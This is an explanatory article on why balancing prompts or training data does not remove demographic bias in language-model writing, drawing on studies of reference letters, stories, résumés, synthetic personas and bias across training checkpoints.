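# Bias in text written by language models: why balanced inputs do not remove it, and what can be done during generation

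## What does it mean to balance the inputs to a language model?

A language model is a computer program that writes by predicting text one small piece at a time, using patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. People use these programs to draft stories, reference letters, biographies and news summaries, and much of that writing describes people. The descriptions can differ with the person's gender, race or age, even when the task gives no reason for a difference. Researchers call this bias, and a common remedy is to balance the requests that go into the model, the text it learns from, or the personal details in a request. These three kinds of balancing act at different points in the process that produces a sentence.

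### How a model writes

A language model writes in tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary typically holds between 50,000 and 200,000 tokens. Given some text, the model calculates the probability of each token coming next. Software then picks one and adds it to the text, and the model calculates again. This repeats until the software picks a special end marker or the text reaches a maximum length. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, gives an example. After the words "The study found that", a model might give "participants" a probability of 8 percent, "women" 6 percent, "men" 5 percent and "students" 3 percent, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. If the software picks "women", the model calculates all later probabilities with that word in the text.

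The user's request, or prompt, is the first part of the text, and changing one word in it may shift the probabilities of whatever follows. Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024), in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, illustrate this with two openings, "The man was known for" and "The woman was known for". They call a difference in the likely next words local bias, and a difference across a whole passage, such as in its overall sentiment, global bias. Local bias can easily grow into global bias because every word the model adds becomes part of the text it predicts from.

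The simplest way to pick a token is always to take the most probable one, but this makes for dull, repetitive prose. Most systems instead draw at random, so that a token with a probability of 6 percent comes up about six times in a hundred (settings can shift these odds toward the most probable tokens or make them more even). The same prompt can therefore yield a different text every time. The procedure for picking tokens is called decoding. In *Societal Biases in Language Generation*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2021) ran experiments to measure its effect on bias, which earlier work on training data had mostly not covered.

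### Two kinds of sampling

The word "sampling" causes some confusion here, because statisticians use it to mean choosing which cases to examine (here, the prompts), while engineers who work on language models use it to mean drawing tokens from the model's probabilities.

One recent experiment involves both kinds of sampling. Dolunay and Arpalıklı (2026), in *Who is feared and who is protected?*, tested whether OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra writes differently about migrant women and migrant men. They devised 18 situations, such as a promotion, a ticket dispute or an illness while alone, and wrote each in five languages, once about a woman and once about a man. Choosing these 180 prompts, half about each gender, was sampling in the statistician's sense. They then sent every prompt to the model five times, because each response is a fresh random draw, and collected 900 texts, 450 per gender. The prompts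 were balanced, but the model drew each response independently, so nothing linked the third text about a woman to the third text about a man.

The repeats matter because a single text could be a fluke, and even a few dozen leave a lot of room for chance. Dolunay and Arpalıklı calculate that if a feature appears in about half of the texts, the estimated difference between women and men is uncertain by about 16 percentage points either way with 75 texts per gender, and by nearly 36 points with 15. An audit with balanced prompts can therefore still draw too few texts to detect a modest bias.

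### Three practices that share a name

The most familiar kind of balancing is to use equal numbers of prompts for each group. In an audit, a systematic test of a system's outputs, the purpose is to compare the groups fairly. If women appeared mostly in prompts about illness and men mostly in prompts about promotions, the subject matter alone might explain the differences between the texts. Using equal numbers for each group in every combination of language and situation rules out that explanation.

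Combinations of traits matter as much as the totals for each trait. A set of prompts can be half about women and half about Black people yet include no Black women. Christian and Mazor (2026) avoid this in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They wrote each of 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, for every combination of two genders and four racial groups, which gives 520 prompts.

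Developers also use equal numbers when they make synthetic data, the artificial texts or records used to train or test other software. Their purpose here is to cover different kinds of people. The developers who describe their work in *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025) wanted a range of demographic characteristics in their data, and some got it by having a model take on the persona of a particular kind of person. *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (2025) uses a more explicit prompt, for exactly four records of the sort found in income statistics, one for each combination of two genders and two races. Being explicit is useful because, according to *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator* (2023), simple prompts that name only the category of text wanted produce data with marked biases,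 for instance towards certain regions.

A dataset can be balanced in one attribute but not in another. For *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) assembled 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers from each of 28 professions. They did not balance the genders within each profession, although they went on to study gender.

A second practice is to balance the training text. The best-known method is counterfactual data augmentation, in which a developer takes a sentence such as "The surgeon washed his hands", swaps the gendered word to get "The surgeon washed her hands", and trains the model on both. If the swapping is thorough, "surgeon" appears equally often with "his" and "her", and the model is less likely to link the job with either. Gallegos and colleagues list several variants. One keeps only the swapped sentences. Another swaps each gendered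 text with a probability of one half, so that the collection does not double in size. A third also swaps first names, pairing men's and women's names by how common they are in the United States.

The method depends on lists of word pairs, which are never complete. Gallegos and colleagues also note that swapping can produce ungrammatical sentences. Gender has pairs like "king" and "queen", but it is much less obvious which words to swap to change a character's age or class. Only people who can train the model can use the technique, which excludes nearly everyone who uses a commercial one.

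The remaining practice is to remove the attribute from the prompt, much as an employer might cover the names on job applications. (An attribute here is any characteristic of a person that the prompt states or implies.) Gallegos and colleagues call the ideal behind this practice "fairness through unawareness", meaning that the model should give the same output as it would if the prompt contained no words identifying a social group. Christian and Mazor wrote a version of each of their 65 decisions that left out race and gender and used "they" instead of "he" or "she". Removing the details this way is quite different from leaving them in and telling the model to ignore them. Compared with these versions, mentioning race and gender typically changed the odds of a "yes" from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, by a factor of about 47, in one direction or the other.

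*Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) describes software that automatically removes the user's identity from the input before the model answers, unless the answer depends on it. Across four standard tests, this reduced the variation in performance between 18 identities by 57 to 89 percent. Those tests measure how well a model answers different users, not how it portrays people.

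Removing an attribute from the prompt has two weaknesses when a model writes about people. Other words, such as a first name or the name of a women's college, may still reveal the attribute. And if a story prompt leaves out the protagonist's age, the model will supply one. Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, asked three models for stories on everyday subjects such as online banking or making friends. When the prompt said only "a person", the main characters had a median age of 30, and only 6 percent were between 40 and 59.

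### Who appears, and how

That result concerns who gets into the text at all. How the text describes them is a separate matter, and the two can come apart badly. Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024), in *Laissez-Faire Harms*, collected 500,000 very short stories from five models of 2023, using prompts that mentioned no race or gender. They inferred race from characters' first names. For the question of who appears they used a simple ratio:

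representation ratio = (a group's share of the characters) ÷ (its share of the population)

A value of 1 means the group appears as often as it does in the United States. In stories about work, the median across the models was 1.34 for White characters and 0.22 for Middle Eastern and North African characters.

Then they asked for stories with a stronger and a weaker role, such as a star student who helps a struggling one. In the classroom stories, the name Maria had appeared 550 times when the prompt assigned no such roles. With roles assigned, it appeared 364 times as the star and 13,580 times as the struggling student. For Sarah, the figures were 10,925 and 5,939. Anyone who only counted the Marias would have concluded that Latina characters were doing rather well. The models and the numbers are long out of date, but it is still possible to make this mistake. Using an equal number of prompts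 per group determines who appears in the stories, but not which roles they are given.

Gallegos and colleagues define social bias as "disparate treatment or outcomes between social groups" arising from historical and structural inequalities of power, and they acknowledge that the term is normative. A difference in how two groups are described is not enough on its own to count as bias. In *Contrastive Analysis of Linguistic Representations in Large Language Model Outputs*, Desimone and Alonso Alemany (2026) compare Spanish texts about people with and without disabilities. Before looking for bias, they set aside words one would expect to differ, such as "cane" or "sign language". They are interested in words like "inspiring", which is unobjectionable in a single text but starts to look like bias when it keeps appearing for one group where the other gets "reliable".

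Bias here means systematic differences in how a model writes about groups, where the task does not justify the differences and they demean, limit or disadvantage one of the groups. Counting can establish that a difference exists, but people have to judge whether the task justifies it, and they will sometimes disagree.

The damage can be representational or allocational. Representational harm comes from how a group is portrayed, such as through stereotypes or insults, or from leaving the group out. Allocational harm is an unequal distribution of things people need, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists jobs, housing, credit, healthcare and education among them. It gives the example that models used in hiring can be more likely to recommend less prestigious jobs to speakers of marginalized dialects. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms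 using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) distinguish what a system does with words from the effect of those words. Only the effect counts as harm, and the same sentence may do more harm in one setting than in another. For example, a patronizing phrase in a bedtime story is a matter of portrayal, but in a letter to an employer it may lose someone the job.

### Kelly and Joseph

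Reference letters are the standard example. In *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT for a letter about "Kelly, a 22 year old female student at UCLA", and for another about Joseph, a male student of the same age at the same university. The prompts mentioned no achievements or traits, so the model had to invent them. It described Kelly as a "well-liked member" of the academic community with excellent interpersonal skills, and Joseph as a "natural leader" and role model.

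These are matched prompts, meaning prompts that are identical except for the attribute under study. The match here is a little loose, because the name changes along with the word for gender, and a first name can also hint at ethnicity, class or generation. Christian and Mazor use more tightly matched templates, which are identical except for race, gender and the grammar that goes with them, and this leaves fewer other explanations for a difference in the output.

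Two letters prove very little, of course, since each is one random draw. What one wants to know is how the letters differ on average, over many draws. That is the conditional gap: the difference between the texts a model writes for two values of an attribute when everything else in the prompt is equal. To put a number on it, a researcher chooses a score *s*, such as the count of leadership words in a text, and compares averages:

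gap = (average of *s* over texts for prompt *c* with value *a*) − (average of *s* over texts for prompt *c* with value *b*)

Here *c* is the shared part of the prompt, and *a* and *b* might be "woman" and "man". Gallegos and colleagues call it invariance when the outputs are identical by the chosen measure. The choice of measure matters because two sets of letters may contain the same number of leadership words and still differ in warmth.

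The texts about migrants show a gap of this kind even though the prompts were exactly balanced. Words to do with threat and suspicion appeared in 36.0 percent of the texts about men and 26.9 percent of those about women, a difference of 9.1 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 3.0 to 15.1). Dolunay and Arpalıklı present this finding as exploratory, and their method counts a sentence that denies a man is a threat the same way as one that calls him threatening. None of their seven primary comparisons, which included agency, vulnerability and care, reached statistical significance. Those seven results do not show that the model treats women and men alike, because some of them are still compatible with a true difference of around 20 points.

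## Why does bias remain when the inputs are balanced?

A short piece of probability shows why balanced prompts leave the conditional gap untouched, and also where that stops being true.

### A pile of letters

Suppose an office uses a model to write reference letters, some about men and some about women, and puts them all in one pile. The probability of finding a given text in the pile is

p(text) = p(man) × p(text | man) + p(woman) × p(text | woman)

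where the bar means "given that the prompt is about a". An attribute with more values has one term for each, so the general form is Σₐ p(a) × p(text | a). Statisticians call this a mixture. The office controls p(a), the share of prompts about each group, and the model supplies p(text | a). The conditional gap compares p(text | man) with p(text | woman). Since p(a) does not appear in that comparison, no choice of p(a) can close the gap.

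Suppose an office uses a language model to write letters, and four in five are about men. The word "leader" appears in 30 percent of the letters about men and 18 percent of the letters about women. The office then balances its prompts to produce equal numbers of letters about men and women.

| | 80% men, 20% women | 50% each |
|---|---|---|
| Letters about men with "leader" | 30% | 30% |
| Letters about women with "leader" | 18% | 18% |
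| Gap | 12 points | 12 points |
| All letters with "leader" | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Women's share of the letters with "leader" | 13.0% | 37.5% |
| Information the word carries about gender | 0.009 bits | 0.014 bits |

The overall rate of "leader" falls because there are now fewer letters about men. The model is writing exactly as before, but someone who tracked only that rate might think its behavior had changed.

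The last row gives the mutual information, which is how much a reader's uncertainty about the person's gender shrinks, on average, on learning whether the letter contains the word:

I = Σ p(a, w) × log₂ [ p(a, w) / (p(a) × p(w)) ]

Here *w* is either "contains 'leader'" or "does not", and the sum runs over the four combinations of word and gender. Both amounts are tiny compared with the one bit needed to identify the gender with certainty in a balanced pile, but balancing raises the figure by more than half. In the lopsided pile, a reader who always guesses "man" is right 80 percent of the time, and seeing "leader" raises the probability of "man" only to 87 percent. In the balanced pile, the same word raises it from 50 percent to 62.5 percent.

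In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) tested how far the weak clues in individual words add up over the hundreds of words in a German résumé. They combined each of 30 real job-seekers' profiles, which contained no names or other personal details, with the same 40 names, half of them men's and half women's. Each model produced 1,200 résumés, with the same qualifications behind every name. The researchers then deleted the names and neutralized gendered nouns, for example changing *Beraterin* (a female consultant) to *Berater*. A simple statistical classifier, using only which words each résumé contained, could still reliably distinguish the men's from the women's. The clues were mostly choices between gender-neutral German synonyms. Whether a name was Turkish or German left much fainter traces.

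A trace of this kind shows that perfectly balanced prompts can produce texts that differ by group in ways no human reader would notice but a screening program might detect. It is not yet bias in the sense used here, since a preference for one synonym over another may harm nobody.

The mixture argument assumes that the model receives each prompt separately. If the office asks for twenty letters in one conversation, the earlier letters become part of the prompt for the later ones, and the mix may influence what the model writes about each person. The argument also assumes that the model is fixed. The model learns p(text | a) in training, so balancing the training text should be able to change it.

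### Balancing the training text

Editing a model's training data can reduce its gender bias. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested this on OLMo 2, a model whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They went back to an early point in its training, edited the documents that came next, and ran that stretch again. Wherever a document mentioned a job for which the model showed a gender bias, they changed every pronoun that fitted the stereotype into one that went against it. They then gave the model sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" and asked whom "she" referred to. The accuracy gap between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical pairings shrank in both model sizes they tried.

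This is good causal evidence because the retrained model saw the same documents in the same order, apart from the edits. However, it comes from a reading test, not from free writing, and the edit was more drastic than balancing because it reversed the stereotype within that stretch of text. Even so, Nadkarni and colleagues conclude that the pairing of jobs and pronouns in the documents is not the only cause of the bias.

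An older study of image recognition suggests where some of the remaining bias may come from. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) trained software to recognize what people in photographs were doing. They measured how often a second program could guess a person's gender from the recognizer's output alone, and how often it could do so from the correct labels. They called this rate leakage, and pure chance would give 50 percent. In the original collection, women cooked about twice as often as men, and leakage was 68 percent from the labels and 77 percent from the recognizer's output. Wang and colleagues then discarded photographs until every action had equal numbers of men and women. Leakage from the labels fell to 54 percent, but leakage from the recognizer's output fell only to 75 percent.

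Their explanation is that a collection can only be balanced on what somebody has labelled. Suppose a collection shows equal numbers of men and women cooking, but children often appear in the cooking pictures and nobody has labelled the children. The recognizer may learn to treat a child as a sign of cooking. Since children appear with women more often than with men across the whole collection, it will then predict cooking more often in pictures of women.

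Part of the gap between 54 and 75 may arise because the second program received raw numerical scores from the recognizer but only yes-or-no labels, and scores can carry more information than labels. This does not affect the comparison between 77 and 75, which are both based on scores. Balancing helped more in a second collection, of photographs labelled with objects, where leakage from the recognizer fell from 70 percent to 63. But it also reduced the training set from 22,826 photographs to 6,156, and the recognizer became much less accurate.

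Text contains many features that nobody has labelled. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue that balancing is limited even in principle, using a sentiment training set of four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive; "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once in a positive phrase and once in a negative one, so the set is balanced word by word. A model can still get every answer right by memorizing pairs of words, and will then misjudge "not very good" because it contains "very good". Balancing the pairs as well would mean that each phrase appears once as positive and once as negative, which leaves the model nothing to learn. Too little balancing leaves unwanted correlations in the data, but balancing everything also removes the meaning, and Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether a workable point exists between the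 two.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that one should look for it. People constantly rely on default assumptions, such as that someone who receives a gift is pleased, and a model without any would understand very little. This argument applies less easily to social groups. There are reasons to want a model to keep the default about gifts but drop one about which sex does the cooking, yet both are correlations in text, and no statistical procedure can tell them apart. Schwartz and Stanovsky acknowledge in a footnote that balancing removes some spurious correlations and helps models generalize.

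The pattern also appears outside toy examples. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) describes an attempt to reweight labelled text so that individual words no longer predicted particular labels. The models still learned the bias, possibly because the reweighting had, on average, worsened the imbalance among pairs of words.

Counterfactual data augmentation, the swapping of group terms described earlier, solves part of this problem. If the swap is complete, every sentence about a woman cooking with her children has a counterpart about a man cooking with his, so the unlabelled context is balanced too. A complete swap also evens out true differences, since a text about a pregnant woman gets a counterpart about a pregnant man. In practice the swap is never complete, and developers often apply it in a short extra round of training, after the model has already learned from a much larger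 body of ordinary text.

The usual tests show a model pairs of sentences, one stereotypical and one not, and count how often it finds the stereotypical one more probable. A score of 50 percent means no preference. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, report the scores of two models before and after augmentation on two such tests, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet:

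| Model and test | Gender, before | Gender, after | Race, before | Race, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, CrowS-Pairs | 60.3 | 58.3 | 67.6 | 71.4 |
| Llama-2, StereoSet | 70.6 | 64.0 | 63.0 | 67.2 |
| GPT-2, CrowS-Pairs | 56.9 | 56.9 | 59.7 | 60.7 |
| GPT-2, StereoSet | 65.6 | 64.0 | 61.6 | 57.3 |

Gender scores improve a little or stay put. Three of the four race scores get worse.

One reason may be that swapped text can be stilted or implausible. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) had a larger model rewrite each swapped sentence with more natural context, then discarded the 30 percent whose meaning was most uncertain under the smaller model. In their tests, plain swapping lowered GPT-2's gender score on StereoSet from 63.2 to 57.3, and the improved version lowered it to 56.1. The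 larger gain was in fluency. Plain swapping reduced the share of cases in which GPT-2 ranked a sensible continuation above a meaningless one from 77 percent to 70, and the improved version recovered most of that loss. Among the twenty most probable gendered words after a given opening, the most common split was 13 female and 7 male before the treatment, and 12 and 8 afterwards.

These models are small, several are old, and choosing between two ready-made sentences is very different from writing a letter. In their own comparison, Lan and colleagues' proposed method does better than swapping, and it does not balance data. It trains the model directly on the conditional gap, using sets of prompts that differ only in the group and penalizing the model when the next-word probabilities for any one group stray from the average across groups. With this method, Llama-2's gender score on StereoSet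 fell from 70.6 to about 55.

### Taking the attribute out

Someone who uses a finished model cannot retrain it, but can leave the attribute out of the prompt. If *z* stands for whatever the prompt still contains, then roughly

p(text | z) = Σₐ p(a | z) × p(text | a, z)

The output now averages over the groups that the rest of the prompt might suggest. If *z* includes the name Kelly, nearly all the weight p(a | z) falls on women, and the average is almost the same as if the prompt had said "woman". If *z* doesn't suggest a group, the weights come from the model's defaults, and the user no longer controls who appears. This happened in the stories about "a person", whose heroes were mostly around 30.

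How much a model can infer about an applicant depends on what information remains in the application. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) tested whether four models could guess the gender and race of job applicants. Given only the name and honorific, the models identified gender correctly in 99.9 percent of answers, though an honorific such as "Ms." is enough to reveal it. They identified race correctly in 93.5 percent of answers for Arab applicants but only 45.8 percent for Black applicants. With the complete application, which also mentioned affiliations and languages, the figure for Black applicants rose to at least 98.5 percent. The researchers had added these cues deliberately, so the result shows that models can use them, but not how common they are in real applications.

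Models also act on such cues. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested models by having them choose between two anonymized résumés that were equally good for the job but differed in details like hobbies, activities and languages. Each résumé in a pair should have won about half the time. When the only difference was a language that no job required, the version associated with Chinese applicants won most often in all four models tested. This controlled test does not estimate discrimination in real hiring, and a hobby can be legitimate evidence of a skill. The test also covered decisions rather than writing, but the same details are available to a model that writes about the person.

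The masking software from *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* deletes not only names but also phrases such as "I am a high school student" when a language model classifies them as irrelevant to the answer. On average, this removed 77 percent of the differences between users without reducing accuracy.

Removing the identity works because two users' questions then become the same string of words, so a model can treat them differently only by chance. Much of the remaining bias comes from the software's misjudgements. People who checked 500 of the rewritten questions agreed with 98.8 percent of them, but the software had, for instance, removed "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair. The software also does not try to handle identities that users reveal indirectly, for example through writing style.

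A further experiment shows that the right information was present inside the model Llama 3.3 whoever the user claimed to be, but the stated identity influenced whether it appeared in the answer. The researchers trained a small classifier to tell true answers from false ones using only the model's internal activity. The classifier's accuracy was 86 to 87 percent across the stated identities. The accuracy of the answers the model actually gave varied more, by up to 3.8 percent.

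Masking is of limited use for writing about people, because a person's identity can be part of the subject, as it is in a biography. Software can delete the identity of someone who asks about tax law, since it is usually irrelevant to the question. But if a user asks for a story about a Turkish grandmother, the software cannot remove those details without ruining the request.

### Filling in the rest of a person

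Developers who create synthetic people instead state the attributes outright. This gives them exactly the mix they want, but only for the attributes they list. The model samples the remaining details from p(text | a).

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested what happens as a model invents more of each person. They drew age, sex, race and state from census data for 1,000 people per American state, so the mix of these traits was realistic from the start. One version used only those facts. In others, a model added details such as income and occupation from fixed lists, then political views and leisure interests, and finally a free description of the whole person. A model then voted as each person would in the 2024 presidential election. When Llama 3.1 both added the details and cast the votes, the census facts alone came closest to the real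 result, while with free descriptions the Democrats won every state. The descriptions also became more positive as they got longer, with frequent use of words like "love", "proud" and "community" and almost no mention of hardship.

Li and colleagues mainly found a drift that affects everyone, rather than a gap between groups. It matters here because the demographic figures stayed correct throughout, so checking the synthetic population against the census would have revealed no problem. The drift did not go in the same direction in every model. One that they tried, Yi-34B, leaned strongly to the right.

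Stereotypes about particular groups are clearer when the model has to choose the group itself. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models the answers to 826 personality questionnaires and asked them to invent a person to match each one. The answers contained nothing about race, yet 99 percent of the people that GPT-4o invented were white. The small version of Llama 3.2 invented only white men. Of the people that GPT-3.5 invented, 91 percent were women.

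Amidei and colleagues then changed the answers to give the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait that psychologists associate with aggression and antisocial behaviour. The share of non-binary people rose from 29 percent to 89 percent in GPT-4o, and from 3 percent to 97 percent in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers know of no research that links the trait to being non-binary or LGBTQ+, and they worry that the models treat these identities as a pathology. GPT-3.5's results barely changed, however, and the larger Llama model produced more men instead. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are of historical interest. Still, balancing an attribute would hide this kind of link without removing it. A developer could require equal numbers of men, women and non-binary people, and the model might still give the unpleasant personalities to the non-binary people.

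One remedy is to let the model choose fewer attributes. *DEEPPERSONA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) draws attributes like age, gender, occupation and location from prepared tables, because a model that chooses them itself tends to pick majority and stereotypical values. If a table assigns occupations without regard to gender, the model can't default to making the nurse a woman. But no table can hold every attribute of a person, so the model still writes the nurse's life story, values and hobbies, and these can be stereotyped.

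### What balancing does achieve

Balancing raised women's share of the letters containing "leader" from 13 percent to 37.5 percent. This helps anyone who reads the whole set of letters or trains another model on it. The share is still below half only because the model uses "leader" less often for women than for men, which balancing cannot change.

The same division appears in models that link pictures with text. According to *CLIP the Bias* (2024), extra training on balanced data works well against representation bias, a tendency to favour one gender overall, because this bias depends on the mix of data the model saw most recently. The training works less well against association bias, such as a link between a gender and an occupation, which declines only gradually as the model spends more time on balanced data.

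Balancing prompts on one attribute can unbalance them on another. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (2024) gives a numerical example, adapted here to prompts for letters. Suppose a quarter of the prompts are about managers, all of them men, and the rest are about other staff, a third of them men. Half of all the prompts are then about men. If the jobs are balanced so that half the prompts are about managers, two-thirds of the prompts will be about men. To avoid this, one has to balance the combinations of job and gender, which here means writing some prompts about female managers.

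Balancing also lets us measure the conditional gap with reasonable precision. If only 50 of 1,000 letters are about women, the 12-point gap in the example has a margin of error of 11 points either way, so it would be easy to miss. The margin falls to about 6 points with 200 letters about women and about 5 with 500.

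## Where do the learned associations come from?

The conditional gap comes from what a model learns in training, which has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, developers use far fewer examples to train it to follow instructions and give answers people like. The model learns most of the associations in pre-training. Whether post-training appears to remove them depends heavily on the test.

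### Learning which words keep company

During pre-training, the model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and the software then adjusts the model slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. If "the nurse said that" appears many times in the training text, and "she" follows nine times as often as "he", the adjustments toward each word cancel out only when the model gives "she" nine times the probability of "he". The model can therefore learn to associate nurses with women without anyone specifying that association.

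Harmless knowledge of language arises in the same way as bias, from words that often appear together. *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep* gives the examples of "peanut butter" with "jelly" and "crystal" with "clear". Words for women likewise appear more often with words about nursing, and words for men with words about doctors.

Raw counts are a poor measure of such links, because a common word like "he" turns up near almost everything. Researchers therefore use pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

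PMI(u, v) = log₂ [ p(u, v) / (p(u) × p(v)) ]

In an invented corpus of 1,000 short passages, "nurse" appears in 20, "she" in 200 and "he" in 300. By chance, "nurse" and "she" would share 20 × 200 / 1,000 = 4 passages. If they share 12, three times as many, their PMI is log₂ 3, or about 1.6. If "nurse" and "he" share 3 passages where chance would give 6, their PMI is log₂ 0.5, or −1. The difference, about 2.6, shows that "nurse" is much more strongly associated with "she" than with "he".

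A difference of zero would mean that "she" and "he" appear near a word in the same proportion as in the whole corpus, which here is two to three, not that they appear equally often.

### When the bias appears

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, followed this learning through more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model that its developers saved at different moments in training. They used CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, the tests from the previous section that count how often a model finds a stereotypical sentence more probable than its counterpart. These are the CrowS-Pairs scores for the smallest version of OLMo 2, with one billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts):

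| Point in training | Share of pre-training completed | Score (50 = no preference) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0% | 46.1 |
| 10,000 steps | 0.5% | 54.9 |
| 130,000 steps | 6.8% | 58.1 |
| End of pre-training | 100% | 59.7 |
| End of post-training | – | 59.7 |

Nearly nine-tenths of the rise came in the first 7 percent of pre-training. (An untrained model does not score exactly 50 because it prefers one sentence to another for reasons unrelated to meaning.)

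The model was learning basic English during the same steps. Its bias score rose with its ability to predict the last word of a passage, with a correlation of 0.89 to 0.96 depending on the checkpoints included. This is weak evidence of a common cause, since any two quantities that rise early in training and then level off will correlate.

Yahia and colleagues compared models' preferences with word associations in the training text, using test pairs such as one that describes Italy as full of either "lazy" or "diligent" people. For each pair, they used pointwise mutual information (PMI) to calculate how much more strongly the stereotypical word was associated with the group than the other word was. They did this on a sample of the training text, counting words up to 40 places apart. In untrained models, this figure was unrelated to the model's preferences. From training step 2,000 onward, models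 tended to lean more toward the stereotype on pairs with a stronger stereotypical association in the corpus. The relation held after the researchers controlled for word frequency and sentence length, and post-training largely preserved it.

This is a correlation, but Nadkarni and colleagues' experiment with edited pronouns is a reason to think the link is causal, at least for gender and jobs.

If the associations come from the corpus, the random numbers that training starts from should matter little. Yahia and colleagues checked this with ten versions of Pythia, another open model, that differ only in their random seed. The overall scores varied little, with a standard deviation of about one point on each test. Scores for single categories varied more. Those for stereotypes about physical appearance spread over 19 points, but CrowS-Pairs has only 72 pairs on that subject, so the spread amounts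 to 14 pairs.

Changing the corpus had effects that would be hard to predict. The researchers compared 25 models that differed only in the recipe for their training text. Leaving out Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50 on both tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Models trained separately on two large corpora scored 61.0 and 61.9 on StereoSet, while a model trained on a one-to-three mixture of them scored 63.5. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality filter rated highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 for another. The comparison included only one training run per recipe, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

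The kind of source can have a clearer effect. Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, trained small versions of BERT, an older type of model, on either Wikipedia or a broad scrape of the web. As model size increased, the models trained on web text produced more negative language about the identity groups in the test, and those trained on Wikipedia showed stronger gender stereotypes. Both patterns probably came from the training text. The web scrape was more negative about these groups, and Wikipedia, though carefully edited, used more male pronouns in articles related to occupations.

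Post-training left OLMo 2's overall score where it was, although some categories moved. The score for nationality rose from 53 to 58, and the one for race fell from 59 to 56. To find out whether the bias still worked in the same way inside the model, Yahia and colleagues scrambled the model's internal representation of the word that named the group, which weakened its preference for the stereotype. They then restored the original activity at one point in the network and measured how much of the preference came back:

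recovery = (preference after restoring − preference when scrambled) ÷ (original preference − preference when scrambled)

A value of 1 means that the preference returned in full. The researchers also put activity from the pre-trained version of a model into its post-trained version, and the reverse. In small models from three families (OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2), the transferred activity restored the preference about as well as the model's own. This suggests that post-training left the internal basis of the bias largely in place.

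Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing requires intervention during pre-training. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because they studied ordinary post-training, which mainly aims to make a model helpful. Lan and colleagues' training method, which directly targets the conditional gap, reduced gender bias in an already pre-trained Llama-2. The largest model Yahia and colleagues studied also had only 13 billion parameters, and none of their tests involved free writing.

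### From the corpus to the finished text

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) studied free text in *How Far Can Bias Go?*. They compared OLMo 7B, a predecessor of OLMo 2, with Dolma, the public corpus used to pre-train it. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted the gendered words that appeared in the same sentence as the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with words for women than with words for men. "Homemaker" had the highest share of words for women, at 84.8 percent.

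The researchers then had three versions of the model write about the same occupations, with prompts such as "On a typical day, the [occupation] ...". The versions were the pre-trained base model, one further trained on examples of instructions and good answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), and one called Instruct that had also learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers collected over three million responses and kept those that used words for only one gender.

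Their main measure is the distance between the observed gender split and an even one, averaged over occupations. With two genders, this is how far the women's share is from one half, so a score of 0.25 corresponds to a typical split of 75 to 25.

| | Average distance from an even split | Overall tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma corpus | 0.25 | Too few women |
| Base model | 0.35 | Too few women |
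| SFT | 0.21 | More balanced |
| Instruct | 0.25 | Too many women |

The base model exaggerated the imbalance in its corpus, from about 75–25 to 85–15, though some of that increase may come from the researchers' decision to discard every response that mentioned both genders. The Instruct model has the same score as the corpus but leans the other way, because the score doesn't include the direction of the imbalance. It wrote about women more often than men in most jobs. Women still appeared less often in jobs traditionally associated with men, especially manual work, than in other jobs, so post-training had raised the number of women without removing the stereotype about where they work.

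Why it raised the number at all is less clear, because the instruction examples also leaned male, by 61 percent to 39, though Thaler and colleagues point out that this is much more even than Dolma. In the data for the Instruct model, the gender imbalance averaged 12.8 percent in the better answers and 20.4 percent in the worse ones. Training toward the better answers and away from the worse ones could push a model toward women, even though both lean male. The researchers did not test this by changing the data. Comparing the models is also complicated because the base model received unfinished sentences and the other two received questions. Within each model, though, neither the type of prompt nor the decoding settings made much practical difference.

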